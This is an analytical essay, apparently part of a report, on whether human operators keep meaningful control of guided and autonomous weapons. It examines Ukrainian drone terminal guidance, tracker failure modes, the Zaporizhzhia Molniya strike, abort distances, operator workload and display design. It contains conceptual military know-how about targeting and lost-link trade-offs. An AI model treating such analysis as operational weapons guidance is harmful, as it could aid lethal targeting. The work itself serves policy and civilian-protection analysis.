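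With lock-on before launch, the weapon's sensor tracks the target while the weapon is still on the launcher. The gunner of a Javelin anti-tank missile puts brackets round a tank in her sight, checks that the missile has locked on, and only then fires. With lock-on after launch, the weapon first flies towards the target. Then either an operator marks an object in the weapon's video, or the weapon's sensor switches on and locks on to whatever matches its program. In Hawley's account of the F/A-18 lost in 2003, the Patriot interceptor's own sensor locked on after launch.

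Terminal guidance is steering by the weapon's own sensor in the last part of the flight. Ukrainians often call it last-mile navigation, which CSIS's *Ukraine’s Future Vision and Current Capabilities for Waging AI-Enabled Autonomous Warfare* defines as starting after the operator has confirmed the target. But a drone that picks its own target needs terminal guidance too, so readers cannot tell from the term "terminal guidance" alone whether the operator or the drone chose the target.

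Guidance passes from the operator to the weapon when the weapon can finish the attack without further input from her. With the guidance module that the Ukrainian company The Fourth Law demonstrated to CSIS, the pilot flips a switch, a red square appears around the target, and software takes over the flying. With VGI-9, another Ukrainian system in the CSIS study, the pilot can still nudge the drone's path after lock-on if the radio link holds. An operator can therefore hand over guidance some time before she loses the ability to intervene.

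### A camera-guided attack from the operator's view

Suppose a drone operator marks a moving truck on her screen. CSIS reports signal delays of two to three seconds on Ukrainian drones. In that time, a truck moving at 15 metres a second travels 30 to 45 metres. If the weapon applies her mark to its latest video frame, the mark lands on whatever is now in that part of the frame. The software should apply the mark to the frame she was looking at and track the truck forward from there.

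A box then appears around the truck, and it has to show what the weapon's tracker has captured. If the screen draws the box at the operator's cursor instead, the box will look right even when the tracker has captured the truck's shadow or the shed behind it.

Before confirming a target, the pilot has to decide whether the tracker has the object she meant and whether she should attack it. The Fourth Law's switch, as CSIS describes it, marks the target, confirms it and starts the attack in one action. That saves time against a fast target, but the pilot doesn't see the red square until the software is already flying the drone in. A separate confirmation would let her check the square before the attack starts.

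When the link fails at 400 metres, the operator's screen may freeze on the last picture, with the box still around the truck, while the drone flies on for another 13 seconds. She knows what it was tracking when the link failed, but not what it has tracked since. A message such as "Link lost at 400 metres, attack continuing" would stop her from mistaking the frozen picture for a good lock. Someone has to choose before launch whether the drone continues or breaks off when the link fails, and she needs to know which they chose.

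After that, she may never learn whether the drone hit the truck, a tree or a different truck, unless a second drone is watching.

### How widely Ukraine uses terminal guidance

The firmest figure comes from CSIS, which found that Ukraine began buying 10,000 AI-enhanced drones in 2024, about 0.5% of the nearly 2 million drones it ordered that year. The true number may be higher because the 10,000 includes only drones that definitely used AI guidance (Breaking Defense, 2025). The software typically flew the drone for the last 100 to 1,000 metres to the target.

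Use has grown since then. Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine*, apparently from the second half of 2025, calls last-mile targeting "fairly standard issue" on first-person-view drones. Axe (2026), in *Suddenly, Ukraine's A.I. Drones Are Everywhere*, dates the technique's large-scale use to 2025 on short-range quadcopters and to 2026 on the fixed-wing drones that attack Russian supply convoys. Litnarovych (2026), in *Ukraine Is Training AI to Hunt Russian Targets*, relays a British report from May that Ukrainian drones use machine vision in the final several hundred metres. None gives the share of drones that use it, and there seems to be no independent count for 2025 or 2026, so "large-scale" could mean a tenth of the drones or most of them.

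People still choose most of the targets. KSE Institute's *The Ukrainian Defense Technology Market* (2026) lists terminal guidance among development priorities but describes AI as still mainly human-in-the-loop. In Euromaidan Press' *Killer robots don't exist yet but Ukraine and Russia are getting closer*, a programmer with Ukraine's National Guard says drones can track, lock on and steer themselves to a target but are not yet independent "killer robots". Russia has similar weapons. The developers of its Tyuvik drone say it strikes by itself after an operator has determined the target, according to Institute for the Study of War's *The Battlefield AI Revolution Is Not Here Yet*.

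Claims about results need more caution. CSIS reports that autonomous navigation raises the success rate from 10–20 percent to 70–80 percent, but it relies on interviews, some with manufacturers. Yaroslav Azhnyuk, founder of The Fourth Law, told the Kyiv Independent about a similar rise, from 20 to 80 percent, based on one brigade's preliminary results with his product. CSIS also says that highly skilled pilots succeed 30 to 50 percent of the time without help, so their gain would be about twofold, compared with the three- to fourfold gain it reports overall. Kateryna Bondar, who wrote the CSIS study, told the Kyiv Independent that she suspects marketing drives much of the talk about AI in drones.

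Even an accurate success rate would not show how often a drone hits something other than the object its pilot marked.

### Three ways to lose the operator's choice

**The tracker drifts to another object.** A simple tracker stores a small patch of the picture and looks for the best match in each new frame. A truck looks different as it turns, so the tracker keeps updating the patch. If a tree hides half the truck, the update includes some of the tree, and after a few more frames the tracker may be following the tree or a car parked beside it. The Kyiv Independent explains that shadows and treelines disrupt trackers that lock on to a set of pixels. A member of a drone unit that tried AI targeting told Euromaidan Press that it coped badly with vehicles on uneven ground. There seem to be no published tests of how often such a tracker switches to another object.

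Tracking drift is hard to notice in live video because each step is small. Showing the operator a still of the object they marked, next to a close-up of what the weapon is tracking now, would make the difference obvious. The weapon could also break off the attack when the tracked object no longer matches the still or moves in a way the marked object could not. Once the weapon loses its link to the operator, only this second safeguard works. If the designers make it strict, the weapon will abandon some attacks on the correct target, for example when a truck passes under trees.

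**The marked object can change status while the tracker works perfectly.** The truck may stop to pick up civilians, or a soldier may drop his rifle and raise his hands. A Russian prisoner quoted by CSIS saw only drones until he surrendered, so a surrendering soldier may have only a drone to signal to. The drone's software will not recognize the surrender. Bondar says that AI trained on Ukraine's footage, which comes mostly from cheap cameras, can tell a tank from a person but not a soldier from a civilian.

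The operator has to notice the change, so the display should keep the target's surroundings in view and show how long she has left to wave the weapon off. The weapon could also have a limit on the time between her last confirmation and impact. At 30 metres a second, a drone that locks on at 100 metres arrives in about 3 seconds, during which someone walking at 1.5 metres a second covers 5 metres. A drone that locks on at 1 kilometre takes 33 seconds, and the person covers 50 metres. The maker of ZIR, a targeting kit in the CSIS study, says it can operate by itself over 3 kilometres, which would take 100 seconds, long enough for the person to walk 150 metres. A ten-second limit would ensure that the confirmation was recent, but it would rule out any attack in which she loses the link more than 300 metres from the target.

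**The weapon locks onto a similar object.** If a truck goes behind a barn and the tracker loses it, the tracker may lock onto a different truck that comes out the other side. Software that recognizes types of object can make this error more likely, even as it reduces drift. The Fourth Law's module is meant to keep tracking a target through shadow and tree cover by recognizing it. If such software recognizes only "a truck", it can't distinguish the target from other trucks.

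The risk grows quickly with the length of the gap. A truck moving at speed $v$ that has been out of sight for $t$ seconds could be anywhere in a circle of radius $vt$. If similar trucks are scattered at random with density $\lambda$, the chance that the circle contains at least one of them is

$$1-e^{-\lambda\pi(vt)^2}.$$

For a truck at 15 metres a second, with five similar trucks per square kilometre:

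| Time out of sight | Radius of the circle | Chance of another similar truck inside |
|---|---|---|
| 2 seconds | 30 m | 1% |
| 4 seconds | 60 m | 5% |
| 8 seconds | 120 m | 20% |
| 16 seconds | 240 m | 60% |

Trucks keep to roads and often travel in convoys, so the chance of finding a different truck would be higher on a supply route. The weapon should search only inside the circle, give up after a few seconds, and break off if it finds two candidates. The display should show "Target lost for 4 seconds, new lock" and ask for a new confirmation. If the red square just jumps to the new truck, the operator can't tell that anything happened. Nobody can confirm a new lock once the link fails, so the cautious rule is to forbid reacquisition from then on.

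### Tracking a chosen object or choosing one

One test of whether the operator chose the specific target is whether the weapon would have attacked another object of the same type just as readily. If so, the operator chose only the type and left the choice of object to the machine. A drone that has tracked one truck continuously since the operator marked it passes this test, because a second truck nearby would not change which one it attacks. The Ukrainian interceptors that Outlook India (2026) describes also pass, because the operator selects an incoming drone and orders the attack before the interceptor guides itself.

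The Kyiv Independent described a trial that is harder to judge. A reconnaissance drone photographed a car from every side and passed the pictures to a cheap attack drone, which flew off to find the car by itself. Rain blurred the attack drone's camera and sent it off course for about 20 minutes, but it reached the car. An operator could choose one particular car this way. Location and appearance together identify the car quite well if it has not moved. If it has, the attack drone can rely only on appearance and might mistake another car of the same model and colour for the target.

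The tank formation that scatters before a swarm arrives raises the same problem on a larger scale. In 20 minutes at 8 metres a second, a tank can travel almost 10 kilometres, so it could be anywhere in an area of about 290 square kilometres. No search limit makes reacquisition reliable over that distance, so the swarm needs an aircraft that has kept watching the individual tanks. If the aircraft has followed seven out of ten, those seven remain designated, and someone has to designate the other three again. Software can still decide which drone attacks which of the seven, because the operator selected them as a group. Just Security adds that if the swarm hunts the scattered tanks and breaks the law of armed conflict, it is unclear whether the commander who approved the original formation as a target would be responsible.

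A drone sent to an area with orders to attack what it finds there fails the swapping test. *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (Castellanos-Jankiewicz, 2026) describes a 2024 test near Bakhmut in which ten drones struck a field and killed at least two soldiers, whom AI had identified as targets. The Ukrainian manufacturer said of the selected area, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The operator's judgment was about the field. It could have been sound if reconnaissance had shown that only enemy soldiers were present, but it would have stopped being sound as soon as anyone else walked in. Ukraine has since tested a system in occupied Crimea that selects its own targets. Цензор.НЕТ's *Російські дрони з ШІ самостійно обирають ціль* reports a former defence minister's claim that the system attacked fuel stores and military equipment and killed no civilians.

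### The Zaporizhzhia petrol station

On 6 July 2026, a Russian Molniya drone exploded beside a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, killing a 19-year-old student and two men. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarizes the evidence from a New York Times investigation published on 24 August, which drew on the findings of Ukrainian officials, drone experts and forensic investigators. The investigators believe that operators programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and left software to pick a target there, probably the propane tanks. The drone never reached the tanks because, according to The Insider, it failed to get round a building near the station.

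| Evidence | What it supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| No antenna for an operator, and no radio signals from the group of about six drones | Nobody steered the drone or approved its target in flight | A drone on a fixed route would also be silent |
| A camera and a small Nvidia computer | The drone could process images on board | It might have used them only to navigate |
| Stored images of the terrain | It could find its way without help | How it selected a target |
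| Code that, Ukrainian experts say, shows which types of target it could recognize | Its makers meant it to find and attack those types | Whether it did so on this flight |

Rzeczpospolita's *Rosja testuje nową broń AI. Są pierwsze ofiary* notes that a missing antenna would not by itself prove that the drone chose its target, so the code is the most important evidence. Officials say they could read the computer from the drone that struck the city because its makers had not encrypted it. But the two intact drones that reporters saw came from earlier attacks, according to Rzeczpospolita, and the article does not show the wreckage of the drone from the fatal strike. Nvidia confirmed that it made the computer in the photograph, which identifies the hardware but does not show what the software did. Russia has not publicly confirmed the account.

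Bondar said that if the findings held up, these would be the first documented civilian deaths from a Russian drone with this kind of AI. The Institute for the Study of War's *Russian Offensive Campaign Assessment, August 25, 2026* (2026) was less cautious, stating that Russia had begun limited deployment of fully autonomous strike drones. It relied on the same New York Times article, so it is not a second source. Three days before the strike, Костенко (2026), in *Росія масово використовує автономні дрони "Молния" зі штучним інтелектом у Запоріжжі*, relayed a warning from a Ukrainian specialist known as "Flash" that Russia was using autonomous Molniyas in Zaporizhzhia on a large scale. The claim therefore predates the deaths, although it too comes from the Ukrainian side.

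The wreckage cannot show what, if anything, the software had selected in the last seconds of flight. The point of impact cannot show this either, because the drone hit something on the way. A recording of the drone's video and the tracker's box could show it, but none seems to be public.

Even if the Ukrainian account is entirely accurate, it is unclear whether the operators or the drone selected the target. The operators picked a particular petrol station, and perhaps the propane tanks were only the part of it to aim at, much as a pilot might pick a battle tank and let software decide where to hit it. Under the swapping test, the drone selected the target if it would have attacked a propane tank in the yard next door. If its software confined it to the station, the operators selected the target and the drone chose only the point of aim. The published accounts do not establish which was the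 case.

Castellanos-Jankiewicz writes that the operators selected "a target category, not a victim". That understates their role, since they had also selected the station. He is right that nobody chose the victims, who were sheltering near the explosion. An operator watching live video might have seen them and called off the attack. The operator might also have gone ahead, because whoever sent the drone had already decided to blow up a petrol station in a city.

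### Whether a prior designation is enough

Defenders of terminal guidance can argue that human judgment stays intact because a person chose the target before the machine took over. Spelled out, the argument needs five premises:

1. The operator knew enough about the object when she chose it.
2. The weapon attacks that object and no other.
3. Nothing important about the object or its surroundings changes before impact.
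4. If something does change, she is no worse placed than a gunner whose shell is already in the air.
5. She and her commander remain responsible for the result.

What the operator knows at lock-on depends on training and on everything that came before, including a narrow or blurred picture. CSIS reports that soldiers learn to use drones with autonomous features in 30 minutes to a day. They can learn how to operate the controls in that time, but probably not when the tracker is likely to fail.

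Nobody seems to have published error rates for how often the weapon attacks something other than the object the operator chose. It is easiest to believe that the weapon will attack the right object when the target is a lone tank in an open field, and hardest when it is one truck in a convoy. The assumption that nothing changes after the handoff is reasonable over 3 seconds but much less so over 100, especially near houses.

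The comparison with a shell is the best part of the argument. A shell can be in the air for half a minute and nobody can call it back, yet few people would say that the gunner made no decision. A guided drone may also be safer for bystanders, because it is less likely to miss. But the drone follows its target, unlike a shell, which lands where the gunner aimed. In 33 seconds, the truck in the example travels 500 metres, perhaps from an empty road into a market that the operator has never seen. The comparison therefore holds for parked vehicles and very short flights.

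Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes the view that whoever deploys a weapon is responsible for its effects, including the precautions taken beforehand. He objects that international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack, and that nobody can check what a drone detected while it was out of contact. This objection is strong for drones that search an area for targets. It is weaker when an operator has marked a specific truck, because the control station can record what she marked, when she confirmed it and when the link failed. Even if whoever deploys the weapon is responsible, that does little to show that the operator's judgment was preserved, because responsibility is separate from judgment.

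A prior designation is enough when the operator has clearly seen an isolated military object and the weapon reaches it within a few seconds. For a longer flight or a busier area, the operator also needs either limits on how long the weapon may continue without her and what it may reacquire, or a link that lets her stop it.

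## Aborting, diverting and recalling a weapon after launch

When an operator calls off an attack in mid-flight, the weapon is still live and has to come down somewhere. People use "abort" and "recall" for several different actions, each of which leaves the warhead in a different state.

| Action | What the weapon does | What happens to the warhead |
|---|---|---|
| Cancelling before launch | Stays on the launcher | Stays unarmed |
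| Wave-off | Breaks off its attack and keeps flying | Stays on board, usually live |
| Diversion | Flies to another target or a waiting point | Explodes at the new target, or stays on board while the weapon waits |
| Destruction in flight | Breaks up in the air | Explodes or falls in pieces |
| Disarming | Flies on or crashes | Stays intact, but should not explode |
| Physical recovery | Returns and lands | Comes back intact, and someone has to make it safe |

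Only cancelling before launch removes the danger altogether. If an attack is called off after launch, the drone still has to attack something, land or crash by the time its battery runs out. Destroying a weapon in flight spares the target but drops fragments on whatever is below, which matters much less at sea than over a town.

Disarming a weapon in flight depends on its fuze, the device that sets off the warhead. Fuzes normally arm only once the weapon is a safe distance from its crew, and not all of them can return to a safe state. A disarmed drone can still hurt people when it falls. A 15-kilogram drone landing at 50 metres a second carries about as much energy as a one-tonne car at 22 kilometres an hour. The drone also leaves explosive on the ground, where someone could find it.

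Physical recovery is rare because most of these weapons cannot land. One exception is Anduril's Roadrunner, an interceptor drone that the company says can fly back and land upright if it is not needed. Operational American nuclear missiles cannot be recalled, and they lack the charges that destroy test missiles if they stray.

### What operators can do with four weapons

The best documented of the four is the Tactical Tomahawk, an American cruise missile that entered service in 2004. Crews could not redirect earlier Tomahawks after launch, though an article from the U.S. Naval Institute (2005) says those missiles could abort their own missions if the chance of destroying the target was too low. *Tomahawk* (2025), a fact sheet from the US Navy's aviation command (NAVAIR), says controllers can send the newer version by satellite link to any of 15 preprogrammed alternate targets or to any GPS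 coordinates. The missile can also circle over an area while they decide.

Descriptions of the other three come mainly from their makers. Switchblade, from the American company AeroVironment, and Harop, from Israel Aerospace Industries, are loitering munitions. Spike NLOS, from the Israeli company Rafael, is a missile that sends video from its nose to its gunner.

| Weapon | What the operator can do in flight, by these accounts | How long the weapon can wait afterwards |
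|---|---|---|
| Tactical Tomahawk | Send it to another target or make it circle | Until its fuel runs low |
| Switchblade | Break off a dive and attack again | Less than an hour |
| Harop | Break off a dive and resume the search | Hours |
| Spike NLOS | Change its target or steer it away | It cannot circle, so it soon has to come down |

A Harop operator who aborts an attack therefore gains time to reconsider, while a Spike gunner has to find an empty field at once.

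Tests support the claims about Tomahawk. C4ISRNET's *Networking enables Tomahawk to hit moving target* (2015) reports that in January 2015 a surveillance aircraft tracked a moving ship and sent its position to a control centre in California, which updated the missile in flight. The missile hit the ship. Defense Media Network's *Navy, Raytheon Demonstrate Network-enabled Tomahawk* describes another test, in which a Tomahawk photographed simulated battle damage, sent the picture to headquarters and circled until controllers in Bahrain redirected it. Shephard Media's *Raytheon demonstrates Tomahawk re-targeting* covers the same test, but both articles rely on an announcement by Raytheon, the missile's maker, so they amount to one source.

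NAVAIR's *Tomahawk test demonstrates time-critical use* describes a Navy test in which people in the field used portable units to send live target updates to the missile. In *The Future is Complex*, Friess relays an American admiral's account of a British team that reprogrammed a Tomahawk by satellite after special forces requested a new target. The admiral added that many leaders don't appreciate how hard it is to connect all the parts of such a network.

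In all these tests, prepared crews sent a missile to a target or redirected it to a new one. The tests are good evidence that the link and the guidance work, but much weaker evidence that a controller would notice a bus beside the original target and call off the strike.

Combat records show little about how often operators redirect weapons after launch. The Navy has fired more than 2,300 Tomahawks in combat since 1991, but that total includes older missiles and does not show how many of the newer ones changed course. Photographs from the 2026 war with Iran show the launch of what looks like a new variant (Sauer and Fabey, 2026, *Iran conflict 2026*), but not whether anyone later redirected the missile. Switchblade, Harop and Spike have also been used in combat. The Israeli military has released videos in which operators steer missiles into open ground after civilians appear. These show that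 a late diversion is possible, but because the military chooses which videos to release, they can't show how often a diversion comes too late.

### The last useful abort point

The last useful abort point is the closest a weapon can be to its target when something changes and the operator can still prevent the hit. If the weapon flies at speed $v$, the distance is

$$d = v\,(t_{\text{link}} + t_{\text{decide}} + t_{\text{manoeuvre}}).$$

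Suppose the video and command delays total 1 second, the operator takes 3 seconds to notice a change and decide, and the weapon needs 2 seconds to turn away. At 50 metres a second, the weapon travels 300 metres in those 6 seconds. If a child runs into the road when the weapon is 250 metres away, it will hit before it can turn away, even if the operator does everything right.

The table keeps the 2-second manoeuvre and varies the rest. The top speed is roughly that of a cruise missile.

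| Speed | Link 0.2 s, operator 3 s | Link 1 s, operator 3 s | Link 3 s, operator 3 s | Link 1 s, operator 10 s |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 m/s | 156 m | 180 m | 240 m | 390 m |
| 50 m/s | 260 m | 300 m | 400 m | 650 m |
| 100 m/s | 520 m | 600 m | 800 m | 1,300 m |
| 240 m/s | 1,248 m | 1,440 m | 1,920 m | 3,120 m |

For a weapon travelling at 50 metres a second, cutting the link delay from 1 second to 0.2 moves the last point at which the operator can abort only 40 metres closer to the target. If the operator is looking elsewhere and takes 10 seconds to react instead of 3, that point moves 350 metres further from the target. Designers of a weapon with a reasonably fast link can therefore gain more by helping the operator notice a change than by speeding up the link.

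The 2 seconds allowed for the manoeuvre may be too few. A weapon with a sideways acceleration of 10 metres per second squared, about the same as gravity, moves only 20 metres off its path in that time. If its warhead throws fragments 50 metres, the weapon needs about 3.2 seconds to miss by that much, which adds another 60 metres to the distance. Pulling out of a 45-degree dive at the same acceleration takes nearly 4 seconds.

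The operator also has to see the change before the weapon passes the last useful abort point. For a first-person-view drone flying at 30 metres a second, that point is 180 metres from the target, but a pilot using a wide-angle camera can only just detect a person at 50 metres. She can abort because of something she saw earlier or heard from someone else, but not because a person has just become visible.

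Narrowing the same camera's view from 120 degrees to 10 lets the operator detect a person at about a kilometre, so at 50 metres a second she has 14 seconds before the 300-metre point. But she doesn't have an even chance of recognizing what kind of object she has detected until about 260 metres, when it's too late to wave the weapon off. To protect people, she would have to wave it off whenever she saw an unidentified speck, and she would then abandon some attacks because of a dog or a bush.

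Because of these delays, a countdown to impact overstates the time she has left to act, by 3 seconds if she has already decided to abort and by 6 if she has yet to notice anything. The screen should instead count down to the last useful abort point, and move that point earlier when the measured link delay grows. The abort button should still work after the countdown ends, since a late command might turn a direct hit into a near miss.

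### How many weapons one person can redirect

A Tomahawk controller has far more time but usually no live view of the target. The missile can fly more than 1,000 miles, which takes nearly two hours, so the controller can supervise several at once. Missy Cummings and Stephanie Guerlain tested how many a controller could handle in an experiment with 42 US Navy personnel at a simulated control station.

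Each operator supervised 8, 12 or 16 missiles. One screen showed a map of missiles and targets, with a time bar for fuel and impact. The other listed which missiles could go to which targets, beside a chat window. New targets appeared every four minutes at the slow tempo and every two at the fast one. Operators had to redirect missiles to these targets in line with the rules of engagement and orders from superiors, and answer questions in the chat window when they had nothing more urgent to do.

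Operators coped with 8 and 12 missiles but did significantly worse with 16, at both tempos. Cummings and colleagues, who summarize the result, note that air traffic controllers show a similar decline beyond 16 aircraft. They also say that situation awareness fell with 16 missiles. This drop is less certain, because Cummings (2004), in *The Need for Command and Control Instant Message Adaptive Interfaces*, reports no significant difference in situation awareness between workload levels and suspects that the questions used to measure it were not sensitive enough. The two accounts may be based on different comparisons, such as between tempos in one and between numbers of missiles in the other.

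Many operators also kept answering chat questions while an urgent retargeting task waited, although the experimenters had told them repeatedly that chat came last. Cummings classed operators as "chatty" if they were still replying ten seconds after the alert. Chatty operators had lower overall scores, but the correlation was only −0.29, which accounts for less than 9 percent of the variation. She calls the analysis exploratory because it was not part of the original design. The behaviour is a more useful finding than the correlation. A ten-second delay matters little when a missile has an hour to fly, but a drone diving at 50 metres a second covers half a kilometre in that time.

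The experiment does not show that one person can safely supervise 12 weapons regardless of type, because its operators sent missiles to coordinates and never had to judge from video whether a target had become unlawful. One person can supervise more systems when the task is simpler. *Supervising and Controlling Unmanned Systems* found that one experienced operator could supervise up to 15 drones, but that result covered only monitoring the drones' health, and a second study examined missions and cameras.

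Cummings and Mitchell (2008), in *Predicting Controller Capacity in Supervisory Control of Multiple UAVs*, explain why such numbers tend to be too high. An older formula estimates how many vehicles one person can handle from the time each can safely go without attention, $NT$, and the time the operator needs to deal with it, $IT$. Cummings and Mitchell added the time a vehicle spends waiting for her, $WT$:

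$$N = \frac{NT}{IT + WT} + 1.$$

If a drone can go two minutes without attention and then needs 20 seconds of it, the old formula, which has no waiting time, gives seven drones. If each also waits 40 seconds before the operator gets to it, the answer is three. (These times are invented.)

In a simulation of one person supervising four armed drones, accounting for waiting times cut the predicted number of drones a person could manage by up to 67 percent. Most of the waiting occurred because operators didn't realize that a drone needed them, a delay that can last from seconds to minutes. The predicted number still fell by 36 percent under "management by exception", in which the machine goes ahead unless a person objects, as it does with an abort button. The simulation estimated upper limits on how many drones a person can manage and did not measure how often aborts fail, but it found that attention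 was the main bottleneck.

Attacks that arrive together are harder still to abort. Suppose eight drones are diving on eight trucks at 50 metres a second, and the operator needs 3 seconds to judge each one. She can't send the eighth drone's abort command until she has judged the other seven, so its last useful abort point moves from 300 metres to 1,350. A single control that waves off all eight would solve this, but it would also abandon attacks that were still justified. That matters fairly little with weapons that can loiter, such as Harop, because she can send each one back in.

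### Whether an abort button gives control

The ability to abort an attack gives an operator control over a weapon only if she is watching, notices a change that calls for an abort, has a working link, has enough time, and has somewhere safe to send the weapon. If each of these five conditions holds 90 percent of the time and they are independent, all five hold together only 59 percent of the time.

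The conditions often fail together. In a mass attack, the operator has less attention for each weapon, the enemy is jamming the links, and the weapons arrive at once. The conditions can also all hold, as when an operator attacks a parked vehicle in daylight after watching it through a steady link for ten minutes. The same abort button gives her a great deal of control in that case and very little in a mass attack.

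A safe place to divert the weapon is the easiest condition to overlook because it is not part of the interface. If a family walks up to a targeted truck in a crowded street, the operator may be able to steer the weapon away from them only by sending it into a neighbouring house. Planners could choose several empty places before launch and store them in the weapon, much as Tomahawk planners store alternate targets. The screen could then show the nearest one the weapon can still reach, so the operator would not have to look for open ground with three seconds left. But someone has to check that those places are still empty.

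If an operator would have fired anyway, an imperfect chance to abort is better than none, which is all a gunner has with a shell. But an abort button may also encourage her to fire sooner. Suppose she would normally wait until she was 90 percent sure of a target, so 10 percent of her shots would be mistakes. With the button, she launches when she is 60 percent sure and plans to check while the weapon is in flight. Even if she stops 59 percent of the mistaken attacks, about 16 percent of her launches end in a mistake, compared with 10 percent without the button.

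One way to avoid this is to reverse the default, so that the weapon attacks only if the operator confirms the target again shortly before the last useful abort point. If she is distracted, the weapon breaks off. The military disadvantage is that it also breaks off if she is merely slow, or if the enemy jams the confirmation.

### When the link fails

None of the usual rules for a weapon that loses contact with its operator is free of costs.

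| Rule | Military cost | Humanitarian cost |
|---|---|---|
| Continue | The weapon may hit a target that is already destroyed or has changed | Nobody can stop it if civilians arrive |
| Loiter | The target may escape, and a circling drone is easier to shoot down | It eventually comes down somewhere |
| Return | The enemy can follow it to the crew, who may get a live warhead back | It flies armed over everyone on the way |
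| Divert | The attack fails and the weapon is usually lost | People may have moved into the "empty" place |
| Disarm | The attack fails, and the enemy may capture the weapon | It can still hit someone, and it leaves explosive behind |

Capture is a real cost, as the Molniya's unencrypted computer showed.

Loitering keeps the most options open because the link may return, but it only postpones the choice. So it needs a time limit and a second rule for what the weapon does when time runs out.

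Any lost-link rule other than continuing the attack also lets the enemy abort the attack by jamming the link. If jamming cuts the link in 40 percent of attacks, an army whose drones break off loses those attacks, while an army whose drones continue may lose very few. This is the strongest military argument for letting a weapon continue, and it helps explain the demand for terminal guidance in Ukraine. The argument is much weaker when the army could attack the same target the next day.

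The Pentagon's directive requires a weapon to complete its engagement within a time, an area and other constraints that match what the commander and operator intended. A weapon that can't do so must "terminate the engagement or obtain additional operator input" before it continues. A weapon that has lost its link cannot obtain input, so it must terminate the engagement. The directive also calls for the ability to disengage or deactivate systems that show unintended behaviour.

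Under these clauses, losing the link does not by itself breach a limit, so a weapon that is still within its permitted time and area may be allowed to continue. If an ambulance enters that area, nothing would make the weapon stop unless someone had made an unchanged scene one of the constraints and the software could recognize the change. The requirement to terminate also doesn't specify whether the weapon should crash, disarm or explode in the air, which could make a great difference to the danger for people below.

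A rule that depends on where the link fails would be better than always continuing or always breaking off. In the 50-metre-a-second example, a weapon less than 100 metres from its target can no longer turn away in 2 seconds, so letting it continue loses no chance to abort. Beyond 300 metres, the operator could still have responded to a new event, so breaking off avoids a strike she might have stopped. Between 100 and 300 metres, the link matters only for events that happened before the weapon reached the 300-metre point, such as when she has already seen a child and is about to press the button.

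The weapon crosses that middle band in 4 seconds, and whether it should continue or break off there depends on the target. Continuing is reasonable against a tank in an open field, but breaking off is safer against a truck beside houses. The software should also ignore very short interruptions in the signal, or they will cause it to abandon attacks. If it waits 1 second before treating the link as lost, the weapon flies another 50 metres, so it can break off only if the link failed at least 150 metres from the target.

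## Deriving displays from an analysis of the work

Several of the display improvements suggested so far came from accidents. Flight 655 showed the need for an arrow beside the altitude, and the Gettysburg showed the need for a warning that the IFF has stopped working. Cognitive work analysis is a method for identifying what operators need to see without waiting for an accident to reveal it. It grew out of research by the Danish engineer Jens Rasmussen and others on helping nuclear plant operators cope with disturbances, including ones nobody had planned for.

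### Procedures and constraints

Designers often start with a task analysis, which lists the steps an operator should follow and the information each step needs. To identify an aircraft, for example, the operator sends an IFF query, checks the flight plan, calls the aircraft by radio and chooses a label. A screen based on that list shows the result of each step, which works well when an engagement goes as expected.

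A work analysis starts with the goals, physical laws, equipment and rules that constrain what anyone doing the job can or should do. *A work domain analysis of shipboard Command and Control* (Chalmers, Burns and Bryant, 2001) describes the result as a map of all the productive routes through the work. A task analysis is more like a set of directions, which stop being useful when a road is closed.

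On the Gettysburg, the IFF failed. A display based on a procedure that relies on friendly aircraft answering gives the operator a field showing whether an aircraft replied. Analysts who started with constraints would list every way the ship can learn an aircraft's identity and what each one depends on. With that information on her screen, an operator could see which sources still worked after the IFF failed. Events are also more likely to depart from the procedure in war than in most other work, because the enemy is trying to make that happen.

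A full analysis has five phases:

| Phase | What analysts work out | Air-defence example |
|---|---|---|
| Work domain | What the system is for, what it consists of and how the parts serve the purposes | The IFF helps the ship avoid shooting friendly aircraft |
| Control tasks | What has to be decided or done | Decide whether a track is a threat |
| Strategies | The different ways of doing it | Compare the track with the flight plan, or ask the carrier |
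| Social organization | Who does it, including software | Software compares, and an operator asks |
| Competencies | What those people must be able to do | Notice when a flight plan is out of date |

The first three phases describe the work and the last two describe who does it. Analysts therefore don't begin by assuming a level of automation.

The last phase uses Rasmussen's three levels of behaviour. Skill-based behaviour, such as keeping a camera on a moving truck, is practised and needs little conscious thought. In rule-based behaviour, the operator recognizes a familiar pattern and applies the response she has learned. Knowledge-based behaviour is slow reasoning about a situation that no rule fits. The crew that shot down the Tornado in 2003 had a rule that seemed to fit, because the aircraft matched the profile of an anti-radiation missile. An operator in that position has no reason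 to start reasoning slowly until she sees that the rule may not apply.

Ecological interface design, which Rasmussen developed with the engineer Kim Vicente, uses the analysis to design displays that show the constraints of the work. The operator can then see relationships she would otherwise have to calculate or remember. The name comes from ecological psychology, which studies what people perceive directly in their surroundings.

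### From the ship's purposes to its equipment

The main tool for the first phase is the abstraction hierarchy, which describes one system at five levels. The example below is for a single air-defence station and adapts the levels that Chalmers and colleagues used for Canada's Halifax-class frigates.

| Level | What it describes | Air-defence station |
|---|---|---|
| Functional purpose | What the system is for | Protect the ship, and avoid shooting friendly or civilian aircraft |
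| Abstract function | Priorities and what has to stay in balance | Time available and time needed, wrongful shots and missed threats, missiles left and attacks expected |
| Generalized function | What has to happen | Tracking, identifying, warning and engaging |
| Physical function | What the equipment can do | Radar range, IFF, radio, interceptor speed |
| Physical form | Where things are and what state they are in | Positions of aircraft, empty launchers, a helicopter landing on deck |

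Moving up a level shows why something is there, and moving down shows how the ship does it. The ship has IFF to identify aircraft, and the crew identifies aircraft to avoid shooting friendly ones. A single piece of equipment can serve several functions. The radar supports both tracking and identifying, so when the crew reduces its coverage for a helicopter landing, the operator is less able to do either.

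Chalmers and colleagues also separate hard constraints, which nobody can break, from soft ones, such as rules of engagement, which a crew can break but shouldn't. The screen needs to distinguish the two, because if it only disables the fire button, the operator can't tell whether the interceptor is unable to reach the track or the rules forbid the shot. A commander's permission could help only in the second case.

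### Time left to decide

To serve both of the station's purposes, the operator needs to know how long she can wait for an aircraft to identify itself before she has to fire. For a track at distance $R$ approaching at speed $v$, an interceptor of speed $u$, and a line at distance $K$ where the interceptor must hit, the time left is

$$T = \frac{R-K}{v} - \frac{K}{u} - s,$$

where $s$ is the time the launcher needs to get ready. The incoming missile in the airfield example is 32 kilometres away once the software has classified it, which leaves 17.5 seconds if a launcher is ready to fire.

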